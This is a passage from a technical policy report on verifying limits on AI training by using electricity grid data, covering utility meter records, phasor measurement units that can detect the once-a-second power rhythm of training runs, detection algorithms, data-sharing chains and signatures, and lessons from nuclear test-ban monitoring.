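Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿* describes how some cryptocurrency mines in China, where the government began a campaign against mining in 2021, posed as cloud computing businesses or data centres to escape regulation. Their electricity load would have matched the business they claimed to run. BTCfans' *More than 300 mining devices seized, state agencies still undermined?* (2021) reports that investigators in Zhejiang province found mining at 20 state-run organisations that year by tracing 36 internet addresses. Miners can be traced this way because they must stay in contact with a cryptocurrency network to earn anything, whereas a training cluster can work without any outside connection.

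### A government's cluster is a different target

Illegal miners usually steal electricity because free power makes mining profitable. A government has no need to steal it and can give its cluster an ordinary meter and pay the bills. The customers' meters would then add up to what the transformer supplies, and TNB's best method would not detect the cluster. The verifier would have to rely on load shape and the customer's stated business, which none of these cases tested on their own.

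The utility would also have less reason to look for undeclared computing. TNB was losing about $200 million a year to miners, so it had a strong reason to find them. A utility gains nothing by exposing a paying customer, and it could get into serious trouble if that customer is its own government. As with the registry, the state could also order the utility to falsify the records.

Large clusters are easier for a verifier to find. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws as much power as 120 typical Malaysian mining sites, and its operators can't move it to an empty shop to avoid drone searches. It also needs a substation connection and a large cooling plant, which take months to build and create records separate from the meter data.

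### Which sites interval data can reveal

A country has few customers that draw 100 MW, so inspectors could ask about every one and would hardly need a statistical test. At this scale, interval data is more useful for checking the registry, because it can reveal a site that declared 60 MW but draws 100 MW.

Around 10 MW, the data can produce a shortlist like the one worked out above, though satellites also do well at this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Meter records could add the most between 1 and 10 MW, because from above a data centre's rooftop cooling equipment looks like a hotel's. False alarms also begin to number in the hundreds or thousands in this range, and the verifier would need good business records to shorten the list. At 100 kW the method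 fails, which matters mainly under the strictest bans or if a developer spreads one training run over many small sites.

The best targets are buildings whose load has recently changed. Most smelters and paper mills have used power steadily for years, while a converted warehouse might go from 0.5 MW to 10 MW in a few months. Utilities keep old readings, so a verifier could look back to before the treaty and rank the newest flat loads first. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. Several hundred inspections could be justified for a one-off search, but not for an annual one.

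Verifiers cannot find every undeclared site from grid data. A site that runs entirely on its own power station has no grid record. A cluster inside an aluminium smelter is nearly as hard to find, because 10 MW of chips would add only about 3% to a steady load of 300 MW.

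## Phasor measurements and the rhythm of a training run

To distinguish an AI cluster from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, which can also draw steady power, a verifier needs a feature of the load that comes from the computing itself. One such feature is the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run, which phasor measurement units (PMUs) are fast enough to record.

### How a PMU turns a waveform into a phasor

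The voltage on a power line swings from positive to negative and back 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country, and the current follows a similar wave. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a report from a US government laboratory, write such a wave as

x(t) = √2 · X · cos(2πf₀t + φ)

where f₀ is the grid's nominal frequency. Its phasor is X∠φ, which combines a magnitude X with an angle φ. The angle gives the wave's position in its cycle relative to a reference that all PMUs share.

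A PMU samples the wave several thousand times a second. It multiplies each sample by a reference signal that rotates at f₀, then takes a weighted average over a short window:

X̂ = (√2 / Σ W[k]) · Σ x[k] · W[k] · e^(−j2πf₀k/fₛ)

Here x[k] is sample number k, fₛ is the number of samples per second, and the weights W[k] shrink towards the ends of the window. The multiplication turns the part of the signal at f₀ into a constant, and the averaging removes most of the rest. The result is a complex number whose length is the magnitude and whose direction is the angle. The PMU stamps it with the time from a satellite clock and sends it on, typically 30, 60 or 120 times a second.

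Power follows from the voltage and current phasors. On a balanced three-phase line,

P = 3 · V · I · cos(θ_V − θ_I)

where V is the voltage between one wire and ground, I is the current in that wire, and the two θs are their angles. On a 230 kV line V is about 132.8 kV, so a site that draws 251 amps with no angle difference uses 100 MW. If the current falls to 176 amps, the power falls to 70 MW. Because the formula uses only the difference between two angles from the same instrument, an error in its clock largely cancels out.

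Engineers judge a PMU by its total vector error, the distance between the measured phasor and the true one as a share of the true one's length:

TVE = |X̂ − X| / |X|

A reading that is 2% too large and one degree off has a total vector error of about 2.7%. The international standard for PMUs allows 3% while the magnitude or angle is oscillating, but this requirement applies only to slow oscillations. For "P-class" instruments, which respond quickly, it applies up to 2 Hz (cycles per second) or a tenth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. For "M-class" instruments, which filter more heavily, it applies up to 5 Hz or a fifth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. At 30 reports a second, the requirement covers a rhythm of one cycle a second for both classes.

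Chatterjee and colleagues compared phasors with the raw waveform in simulation. A 1 Hz power swing appeared almost the same size in both. But a 20 Hz swing of 4.8 MW appeared so much smaller in the phasor data that it stayed under a 3.5 MW alarm limit, even at 120 reports a second.

### Why training makes a site's power swing

To train one model on thousands of chips, developers usually divide each batch of data among them. In the compute phase, every chip calculates how the model should change to fit its own share of the data. In the communication phase, the chips exchange and combine these results. The next round, called an iteration, can't start until the slowest chip has finished, so thousands of chips alternate in sync between heavy computation and waiting.

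*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a power model of this cycle that Ko and Zhu developed in 2025 for studying grid stability. In the model, iterations repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, the compute phase takes 55 to 80% of each iteration, and power draw falls by about 30% during communication.

Suppose a cluster draws 100 MW in the compute phase, which takes up two thirds of each one-second iteration. If its draw drops by 30% for the remaining third, it swings by 30 MW every second, between 100 MW and 70 MW, and averages 90 MW. The true swing is probably somewhat smaller, because some of a site's load, such as part of the cooling, doesn't follow the chips. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this constant overhead is about 23% of the total at peak, and the main run accounts for 90% of the rest. With those shares, a 100 MW site would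 swing by about 21 MW.

The swing is this large only because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. A 100 MW site holds about 77,000 H100s. If each chip's draw rose and fell by the same proportion at its own random times, the changes would mostly cancel and the total would vary by only about 0.1 MW. Conventional data centres draw power smoothly for this reason, since they run many unrelated tasks. Inference also lacks a steady rhythm, because the servers keep adding and removing users' requests. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the draw of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, by only a few watts out of 370, since one chip has no others to wait for.

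### Why slower readings miss the cycle

A 15-minute reading of the 100 MW cluster covers about 900 iterations and averages them to 90 MW. The cycle could affect the reading only through a part-finished iteration at the end of the period, which could change the average by at most about 7 kW. More accurate sub-metering wouldn't help, because averaging removes the swing.

SCADA readings have a different problem because they are closer to snapshots. A control room that polls every four seconds would see some readings near 100 MW and others near 70 MW. If each iteration lasted exactly one second, every reading would land at the same point in the cycle and the load would look flat. If it lasted 1.1 seconds, the readings would show a false 11-second cycle. This effect, called aliasing, occurs whenever an instrument takes fewer than two readings per cycle.

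A PMU that reports 30 times a second takes about 20 readings during the compute phase and 10 during the communication phase. It can represent rhythms up to 15 Hz without aliasing, although its filter weakens the faster ones.

Aliasing affects PMUs too when the oscillation is fast enough. In October 2024 a cryptocurrency mine in Texas produced a power oscillation that appeared in PMU data as about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW peak to peak. A recorder taking 20 samples per 60 Hz cycle showed that it was really about 23 Hz and 50 MW, Chatterjee and colleagues report. *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* (2026) found in simulations that PMU data can still reveal fast oscillations if the test covers a narrow band of frequencies, although the data understate their size. That would be enough for a verifier that only needs to know whether a rhythm is present.

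### A year of PMU data from a Virginia data centre

The most informative field record comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest concentration of data centres, in northern Virginia. In July 2025 one of its 230 kV lines went out of service, and the power on another line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW. The swings set off overload alarms intermittently, because the control room's SCADA readings captured only some of the peaks. Operators linked the swings to the outage, and the grid appeared to have become unstable.

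In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) used PMU data at 30 readings a second to trace a swing on the grid to a data centre rated at 100 MW. The swing's main frequency was 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, with further peaks at multiples of that frequency. They compared how strongly each line took part in the swing, which pointed to one of the data centre's two supplies. The way voltage and power moved relative to each other there confirmed that the data centre was causing the swing and not just passing it on.

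The full day's data showed the same rhythm in the data centre's load before the outage. The outage had only rerouted the data centre's power onto a single line, where the swings were easier to notice. The swings had paused shortly before the outage, so the outage appeared to have started them.

The team then went back to June 2024, when that supply entered service, and found that the rhythm had changed several times:

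| Main rhythm | Time per cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | Nearly a year after the supply entered service |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | The most common across the year |

Each pattern lasted at least several days. The 0.2 Hz rhythm drifted in December 2024 but held steady in 2025, so it may have had different causes in the two periods.

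This is strong evidence that a utility's existing instruments can detect the rhythm of a data centre's load and trace it to its source. It is weaker evidence that the load was AI, because Mishra and colleagues call the pattern a load duty cycle and never identify the work behind it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, discusses the record alongside AI training but adds no evidence that the site was training a model. The swing of 10 to 15 MW is about half of what the earlier estimate gives for a 100 MW training cluster, so it would fit a partly full site or one that ran training alongside other work.

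Most of the other oscillations measured at data centres came from electrical equipment. Cheerla describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation on Dominion's grid that lasted about two hours, which the data centre's owner traced to its uninterruptible power supplies (battery units that protect the computers from power interruptions). At a Meta data centre in 2017, an interaction between server power supplies and the site's wiring produced components at 49 and 71 Hz. Those are 11 Hz on either side of the 60 Hz grid frequency, so in phasor data they would appear as a single 11 Hz oscillation.

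A verifier could therefore treat rhythms above about 5 Hz as probable equipment faults and look for iterations below that. The division isn't perfect because, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, activity within a compute phase can also cause fast fluctuations. They reproduce a real AI data centre's load profile, which has both fast and slow variation.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for a site whose operator declares that it runs inference but might be training a model there instead. The verifier's only tool is a power meter that the operator doesn't control.

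The main difficulty is that the rhythm of a training run varies. One slow chip delays all the others, and overheating or congested network links can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency loses the signal as it drifts, so the detector uses a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers developed to follow drifting tones.

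It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame, it calculates how much of the variation in power occurs at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

Next it converts the spectrogram into a contrast map. If S(k, j) is the strength at frequency k in frame j, the contrast is

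L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln (median strength in frame j)

A frequency at the median strength has a contrast of 0, and one ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. Dividing by each frame's median keeps a general rise in activity from being mistaken for a rhythm.

The detector then looks for the path through the map, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

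N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j. The second sum penalises changes in frequency. With λ set to 1, each move to a neighbouring frequency (0.0625 Hz away) lowers the score by one point. A path can follow a strong signal as it drifts, but jumping between random peaks adds little to its score.

A rhythm ten times as strong as the median in every frame has a V of 2.3 if it stays at one frequency. If it drifts up by four steps during the five minutes, the path loses four points in total, and V falls only to about 2.2.

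There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to check individually. The detector instead works forward one frame at a time and keeps only the best path to each frequency, since a worse path to the same point can never become the best one overall. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons and still gives an exact answer.

The last step is to set a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated sites that run inference as declared, along with a few small training and fine-tuning jobs (further training of a finished model), and chose the threshold that 1% of these sites would exceed, about 0.91. An inference site in their example scored 0.73.

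### Results when nobody is hiding

In simulations of operators who train openly, the detector used a single five-minute window and had a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught all runs when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift tested. These rates were within 4 percentage points of the theoretical best for any test. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

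These figures suggest that a site's total power draw can reveal at least whether a large synchronous training run is under way. This challenges the view of Harack and colleagues (2025) that large-scale power signatures reveal very little about the computation behind them.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute windows and an innocent site would set off the detector about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They score each one by how unusual it would be at an innocent site, multiply the scores as the day goes on, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites set off this alarm within a day. By their formula, two windows in a row that outscored all 5,000 of their innocent comparison windows would be enough to raise the alarm, so an open training run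 could trigger it in ten minutes.

A modest meter is enough to keep detection at about 90% or better if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Averaging over a full second cancels a one-second cycle completely, so detection falls to 32% even at 20 readings a second.

The figure of two readings a second is for a meter with no anti-aliasing filter. On such a meter, rhythms between 1 and 1.5 Hz show up at false frequencies, where the detector can still find them. A sharp filter would remove these rhythms, so a meter with one would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

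The ordinary PMUs that grid operators already use easily meet these requirements. At 30 reports a second, the standard's reference designs average over about 0.03 seconds in the P class and 0.32 seconds in the M class. But a verifier using these PMUs would have to trust the utility that owns them. Kimpson and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the verifier owns the meter.

The biggest weakness is that all the power data is simulated. Ko and Zhu's training model agrees in general terms with public power traces, but they couldn't test it closely because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The inference model is weaker still, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how inference servers work and haven't checked it against real measurements. If real inference is more rhythmic than their model, the false-alarm rate will be higher than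 1%.

Some inference is probably more rhythmic. Servers that only process incoming prompts, or that work through a large batch of test questions offline, can repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, and so can scientific computing. The detector finds a persistent rhythm but doesn't identify its cause.

A chip's power management can also create a rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an A100. Power management is unlikely to explain Dominion's 0.40 Hz rhythm, even though it is in this range, because the swings of chips that adjust their power independently largely cancel out. Even if 77,000 chips each cycled by 120 W, the most that the simulations assumed, the combined swing would be only about 33 kW, compared with the 10 to 15 MW that Dominion recorded.

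A verifier could reduce these false alarms by listing each site's known harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site to make the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could hide training by running it at one of the listed frequencies.

The Dominion record also suggests that the search band may start too high. Chatterjee and colleagues put the iteration rhythm at 0.1 to 1 Hz, and the most common rhythm at the Dominion site was 0.2 Hz, below the detector's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The detector might still detect such a site from multiples of its main rhythm, at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Otherwise the verifier would have to search lower frequencies, which requires longer frames.

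Sites that are allowed to do some training are harder to monitor. The rhythm of a run doesn't show how many operations it has used, so the detector can't show whether a permitted small run has grown into a forbidden large one. The detector is most useful at sites that declare they do no training, where an alarm gives an inspector a specific reason to look inside.

### Slower data and several sites at once

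Few customers have a PMU nearby, so it would help if SCADA data could serve some of the same purposes. Dominion has tried this with real readings. In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) took SCADA data from 46 transformers at 12 substations, recorded about every four seconds, and averaged it by the hour. They grouped the transformers by the shape and range of their daily load, which separated homes and shops from data centres. The groups also suggested different types of data centre, but the researchers don't think the method can classify them precisely, partly because one transformer may supply a mix of customers. Slow data can therefore help a verifier find data centres, but not learn what they are computing.

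Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, tried to detect training spread over several sites. Their method looks for periods in which the power at different sites rises and falls together, without needing to resolve each iteration. From 30 seconds of readings, it calculates how the sites' loads vary with one another and what share of the total variation a single common pattern explains. With three sites, the share is one third if they are independent and 100% if they move in perfect step.

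They tested this on three simulated data centres of 200 to 250 MW, with one reading a second. The method flagged 52% of the windows in which the sites were synchronised, but also 20.8% of the normal ones, and it found only 5 of 13 synchronised episodes. A cooling cycle in all three simulated buildings made them look related when they weren't. The test is also partly circular, because the true episodes were identified from correlations in the same data. Real SCADA systems often take readings less than once a second, so results in practice would probably be worse.

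In a companion study, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes*, used 20 readings a second from three simulated sites. After 60 seconds the detector could tell synchronised sites from independent ones with 77% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would have given 67%. Accuracy improved with time, and the authors fitted this formula to the results:

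AUC(T) = Φ(0.14 · √T)

AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random synchronised case above a random independent one, T is the observation time in seconds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measured AUC at 60 seconds was 0.84. If the formula holds beyond one minute, which nobody has tested, five minutes would be enough to reach 0.99.

The methods in both studies perform much worse than the single-site detector, but they address a different problem. A developer can split one run among several sites that look unrelated on a registry, and a shared pattern in their power use could link them. PMU time stamps make such comparisons easier because they show exactly when each site's load changed. However, neither study shows that this would work for a rhythm of about one cycle a second. The companion study's simulator updated the loads only twice a second, too slowly to reproduce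 that rhythm. Sites that exchange results only occasionally would also share less of a pattern.

### Where the PMU has to be

A PMU at the point of interconnection, with sensors on the site's own supply lines, measures everything the site draws from the grid. A PMU elsewhere measures the voltage at its own location and the current on lines that serve many customers. The data centre's rhythm may still appear in those measurements, but it is much weaker.

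In the Dominion record, the swing was obvious at the data centre's supply but faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation it spread over several lines and transformers, and Mishra and colleagues found no relevant effect on the four generating units of the nearest power station. They could trace the swing to its source only because Dominion had recorders at the data centre's substation and the ones around it.

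When about 3,800 MW of data centre load dropped off in July 2026, the frequency of the whole grid rose to only 60.092 Hz, according to Cheerla. In proportion, a 30 MW swing would move it by less than a thousandth of a hertz. The effect could be larger if the swing matched one of the grid's natural rhythms. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated a grid with AI data centres and found that its frequency oscillated at about 1 Hz along with their demand. With an extremely high share of data centres, the oscillation reached about 0.5 Hz from peak to peak, enough to endanger a real grid. A distant PMU could easily detect an oscillation that large, but so could anyone else monitoring the grid.

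PMUs at large customers are uncommon. *Generation of Synthetic Multi-Resolution Time Series Load Data* (2021) used two years of data from almost 500 PMUs at a major American utility and found that they fully measured a load at only 12 locations. A verifier that obtained a country's existing PMU data would therefore get a detailed and sensitive picture of its transmission network, but direct measurements of few of its data centres. It would learn more about the data centres from a few dozen well-placed instruments.

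### The rules that could put recorders at data centres

Grid operators have their own reasons to want fast measurements of data centres. Several now limit how much a large load may swing, and checking these limits requires an instrument much faster than SCADA. Chatterjee and colleagues and Cheerla describe the following limits, some of them still proposals:

| Operator | Limit on repeated power swings |
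|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | No repeated change of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds |
| American Transmission Company (US Midwest) | 25 MW from peak to peak for oscillations above 0.1 Hz |
| Southern Company (US Southeast) | 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz; 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz |
| Long Island Power Authority (New York) | 10 MW in any narrow band between 1 and 5 Hz; 20 MW across that range |
| AESO (Alberta) | 16 kW in any 100 milliseconds |

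A 30 MW swing once a second would break all of these limits. The owner would have to smooth the swing before it reached the grid, which would also weaken the signal a verifier is looking for.

Some rules also specify the instrument. Long Island requires raw waveform data with at least 600 samples a second and doesn't accept PMU data. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, plans to require recorders with a higher resolution than ordinary PMUs. NERC has said that 30 or 60 reports a second are too few for the fastest oscillations, and that 120 or 240 would be more accurate.

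These requirements exceed what an AI verifier needs, since the rhythm of a training run is slow enough for any modern PMU to measure. But they would put a suitable instrument in the right place, and the utility would pay attention to its readings.

California's grid operator, CAISO, published a proposal in June 2026 about how data centres should behave when the voltage dips. A site would have to stay connected through a severe dip lasting up to 0.15 seconds, and return to 90% of its previous power within three seconds of the voltage recovering. The proposal adds up the durations of all dips in any 10-second period. SCADA readings could not be used to check compliance, because an entire dip could occur between two readings.

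NERC's non-binding alert of May 2026 covers instrumentation as well as modelling. According to Cheerla, it doesn't specify any field check of whether a site behaves as its model predicts. NERC's board adopted the mandatory standards on 26 October 2026, including one on connection studies and modelling data, but they still need FERC's approval.

Recorders installed under these rules would be there to protect the grid, so they might not keep the data a verifier needs. Many waveform recorders save data only when a fault triggers them, and would miss months of steady training. A PMU that reports continuously is more useful to a verifier, as long as the utility stores the readings. Dominion's engineers were able to discover that the data centre's rhythm had changed only because the utility had kept about a year of readings.

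Even a perfect recorder at the point of interconnection cannot always show whether a training run has stopped. Cheerla, citing *Data Center Load Reductions* (2026), notes that a cut in computing and a switch to backup generators can produce identical readings there. If a site's rhythm disappears along with most of its load, the run may have ended or may be continuing on the site's own power.

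## How the data would travel from grid operator to verifier

The recorders that utilities install at data centres send their readings to the grid's control rooms. To reach an international verifier, the readings would have to leave the country, and most governments would want them to pass through one of their own agencies first. Every handover gives somebody a chance to change the data, lose it or hold it back.

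### From the substation to the verifier

The 100 MW cluster from the previous section is on a 230 kV line that carries 251 amps. A PMU can't take that voltage directly, so transformers in the substation scale the voltage and current down to roughly 100 volts and a few amps. The PMU sends its phasors to a concentrator, a computer that lines up the readings of several PMUs. The concentrator forwards them to the transmission operator's control room, which displays them and archives at least some.

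The rest of the route doesn't exist yet. In the simplest version, the operator would send a copy of the data to a national authority, such as the energy regulator or the ministry in charge of the treaty. The authority would remove whatever it had no duty to share and send the remainder to the verifier.

| Stage | Who holds the reading | Who could change it | What a signature made inside the PMU would show |
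|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and wiring | Utility or site owner | Anyone with access to the substation | Nothing, since the PMU has not signed anything yet |
| PMU | Utility or site owner | A technician who alters its settings, or a thief who copies its key | Which PMU's key signed the reading |
| Concentrator, control room and archive | Transmission operator | The operator's staff, or an intruder on its network | Any edit to a signed reading |
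| National authority | Regulator or ministry | Officials | Any edit, and any gap in a numbered series |
| Verifier | International body or other treaty party | Its own staff, or an intruder | Any edit, including one by the verifier |

Some changes to the data along the way will be innocent, since archives often save space by dropping readings that barely differ from the one before, and operators fill gaps and correct obvious errors. A verifier would need the original readings as well as the cleaned ones, because a digital signature made on the originals will not match the data after a correction, even an honest one.

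### What signatures and seals prove

To sign a reading, the PMU first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the instrument. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the reading. If an official changes 100 MW to 60 MW, the signature no longer fits, and the official can't make a new one without the private key.

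A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. It doesn't prove that the data is true, because a state could falsify a PMU's inputs and the PMU would still sign the result. If the control room signs instead of the PMU, the signature proves only that the control room sent the reading, and it can't reveal edits made between the PMU and the control room.

PMUs have traditionally sent their frames with only a checksum. This catches transmission errors, but anyone who alters a frame can calculate a new checksum. A stronger option is HMAC, a code that sender and receiver calculate from a shared secret key. A poster by Mukhortova for the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, compares HMAC with digital signatures and lists non-repudiation, which means that the signer can't later deny having signed, as a benefit of signatures only. With a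 shared key, either side could have made the code, so a state accused of cheating could claim that the verifier had invented the evidence. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many parties.

Authentication then depends on keeping the signing keys secure. Craft notes in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* that authentication needs a trusted system for generating and distributing keys. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for AI chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its position. A state that stole a PMU's key could sign invented readings that would pass authentication.

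A tamper-evident seal protects the box as a signature protects the data. If nobody can copy the seal, finding it intact shows that nobody has opened the box since an inspector closed it. The seal can show that the box is connected to the right wires only if it also covers the connections.

### Who holds the records

In the United States, about 3,000 utilities hold the meter records. Seven regional operators run the high-voltage grid for roughly two thirds of the country's demand, and elsewhere the utilities or federal power agencies run it themselves. No federal agency collects interval data on individual customers. A verifier could hardly negotiate with every utility, so the federal government would have to make them report to one national body. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, is an obvious candidate for the largest sites, but its authority does not cover local distribution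 networks, where a 1 MW site would connect. Collecting those records would require action by state regulators or a new federal law.

Getting the data would be much simpler in China, where two state-owned companies hold nearly all the records. State Grid Corporation supplies more than 1.1 billion people, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces and regions. A verifier would also need data from Inner Mongolia Power, which serves the western part of that region, including Hohhot and Ulanqab, which have attracted many large data centres.

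Concentration makes the data easier to collect but also easier to interfere with, because one government instruction could reach almost every record. A covert American project would need a particular utility's help, and that utility could quite possibly be a private company whose employees might disclose the project.

Most EU countries have a single transmission operator, although Germany has four. Meter records are spread among roughly 2,500 local network companies across the EU. Denmark's transmission operator, Energinet, already collects the readings of the country's electricity customers in a central hub for its own purposes. A search there for large, flat loads would need one query, while the same search in Germany would involve hundreds of companies.

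### Four ways to share the data

The most open design is a raw stream, in which the verifier receives every frame as the PMU produced it, within seconds. A PMU at a site with two supply lines might report three voltages, three currents for each line and one spare, or 10 phasors in all. At 8 bytes per phasor and 60 frames a second, the volume is

10 × 8 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 415 MB a day

Phasor data from 100 sites would come to about 41.5 GB a day, or 3.8 megabits a second, about as much as one high-definition video stream. Time stamps and other fields would raise this by about a third. Signing every frame with a typical 64-byte signature would add another 330 MB a day per site, but signing once a second would add only 5.5 MB. Phasors from all of the roughly 1,360 American data centres that could exceed NERC's proposed threshold would need little more than 50 megabits a second in total. Moving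 and storing the data would therefore be easy, but governments will dislike how much the voltage angles in a raw stream reveal about their networks.

A state could instead share delayed or coarsened records. A year of 15-minute readings for 30,000 large customers is about 17 GB, less than half a day's raw stream from 100 sites, and would be enough to search for flat loads. But averaging over 15 minutes removes the rhythm of training. For declared sites, a better compromise is to send only the site's total power, four times a second. That takes 2.8 MB a day and keeps the rhythm that the detector by Kimpson and colleagues relies on, while leaving out the voltage angles. The PMU itself should average the readings and sign the result, because if the ministry did this, the verifier would have to trust the ministry.

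A 100 MW site can perform 10²⁵ operations in three days, so if its records arrived 65 days late, the developer could finish more than 20 runs of that size before the verifier saw the records of the first. A delay of a few days would protect against someone using the data to time an attack on the grid and still leave a chance of stopping a longer run.

Under the most restrictive design, the readings stay in the country and the verifier receives only answers to agreed questions. The verifier might ask whether site 14 drew more than 60 MW in March, or how many customers above 1 MW have a load factor over 0.8 and no registry entry. Harack and colleagues propose a version of this, in which a state's declaration is compared with the verifier's own estimate. Without further safeguards, the state could prepare whatever records gave the answer it wanted. As one remedy, the operator could send the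 verifier a 32-byte hash of each day's records at the end of that day. If inspectors later ask to see a particular day's records, they must match the hash, so nobody can rewrite them after hearing the question. Other cryptographic methods could prove an answer correct without showing any readings.

In the last design, the verifier installs its own meter where a declared site connects to the grid, so it doesn't rely on the state's instruments. The meter has the verifier's own key and seals, and preferably its own communications link. This is a trusted measurement, meaning one that the verifier takes itself or gets from a source outside the inspected state's control. Baker and colleagues want such sensors inside data centres, but they list finding or designing suitable ones among the unsolved problems, along with tamper-proof enclosures. Measuring at the grid connection is easier, since utilities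 have metered large customers there for decades.

The host would worry that the meter was also a spying device. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, dealt with the same worry about the radiation detectors that inspectors brought across the border. The treaty's implementing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, adopted a series of agreements, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Under one from 2017, each side could put its own seals on the cases of the visiting detectors, and any detector found to measure anything except neutrons had to leave the country. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to a meter that records more than the agreed power readings.

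To find undeclared sites, the verifier would still need the utilities' records, with all the weaknesses of the chain that delivers them.

### What neighbouring grid operators already exchange

Grid operators send each other live data across borders using ordinary instruments that were not installed for a treaty. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, partly because operators couldn't see trouble building on neighbouring networks. Under today's NERC standards, the coordinator for each region specifies the data it needs, and the companies there must supply it. Control rooms, including Canadian ones, exchange readings every few seconds, and many also share PMU data.

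In November 2006, a badly coordinated line disconnection in Germany split the continental European grid into three and cut off some 15 million households. A 2017 EU regulation requires the transmission operators of a synchronous area, a region whose grids share one frequency, to exchange live data on frequency, cross-border flows and total generation. They share line-by-line detail only with the operators whose grids those lines affect.

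Hostility between governments need not stop this cooperation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania shared a synchronous area with Russia and Belarus until February 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had to continue coordinating with the Russian side to keep their grids running.

Operators in one synchronous area depend on each other, so an operator that sends false data risks its own blackout. A line between two countries also has a meter at each end. If one operator reports 500 MW leaving and the other measures 490 MW arriving, losses explain the difference, but a report of 400 MW leaving would stand out. The verifier would have neither safeguard for a Chinese data centre, because both ends of its supply line are in China and the American and Chinese grids aren't connected. The verifier would also be asking for customer data, which neighbouring operators seldom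 need from each other.

### The test ban's monitoring stations

The monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best model for a raw stream. The treaty has never entered into force, but the CTBTO has built most of the system. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in the plan. The stations detect explosions through vibrations in the ground, sea and air or collect radioactive traces. A dedicated network carries the readings to a data centre in Vienna, and they reach governments in near real time, according to *Putting the CTBT into Practice*. The system moves more than 30 GB a day in both directions, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The raw stream from 100 PMU sites would exceed the traffic of the whole test ban network by about 40%.

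The stations authenticate their data at the source. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also called for signed commands to the stations, tamper protection for the sensors and a short-term archive at each station. A PMU network for an AI agreement would need the same things. A forged command could change an instrument's scaling without anyone tampering with the data, and a local archive lets a station resend its readings after a communications failure.

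The host states own and run the stations. In Norway, for example, the research institute NORSAR operates six of them and also serves as the national data centre. The CTBTO trains nominated operators to handle the stations' keys, and many of these operators are presumably the hosts' own employees. The test ban system therefore resembles a utility sending in its readings, and it shares the weakness that a host can stop sending data, which signatures cannot prevent. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site that released radiation, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Moscow replied that sending the data was voluntary.

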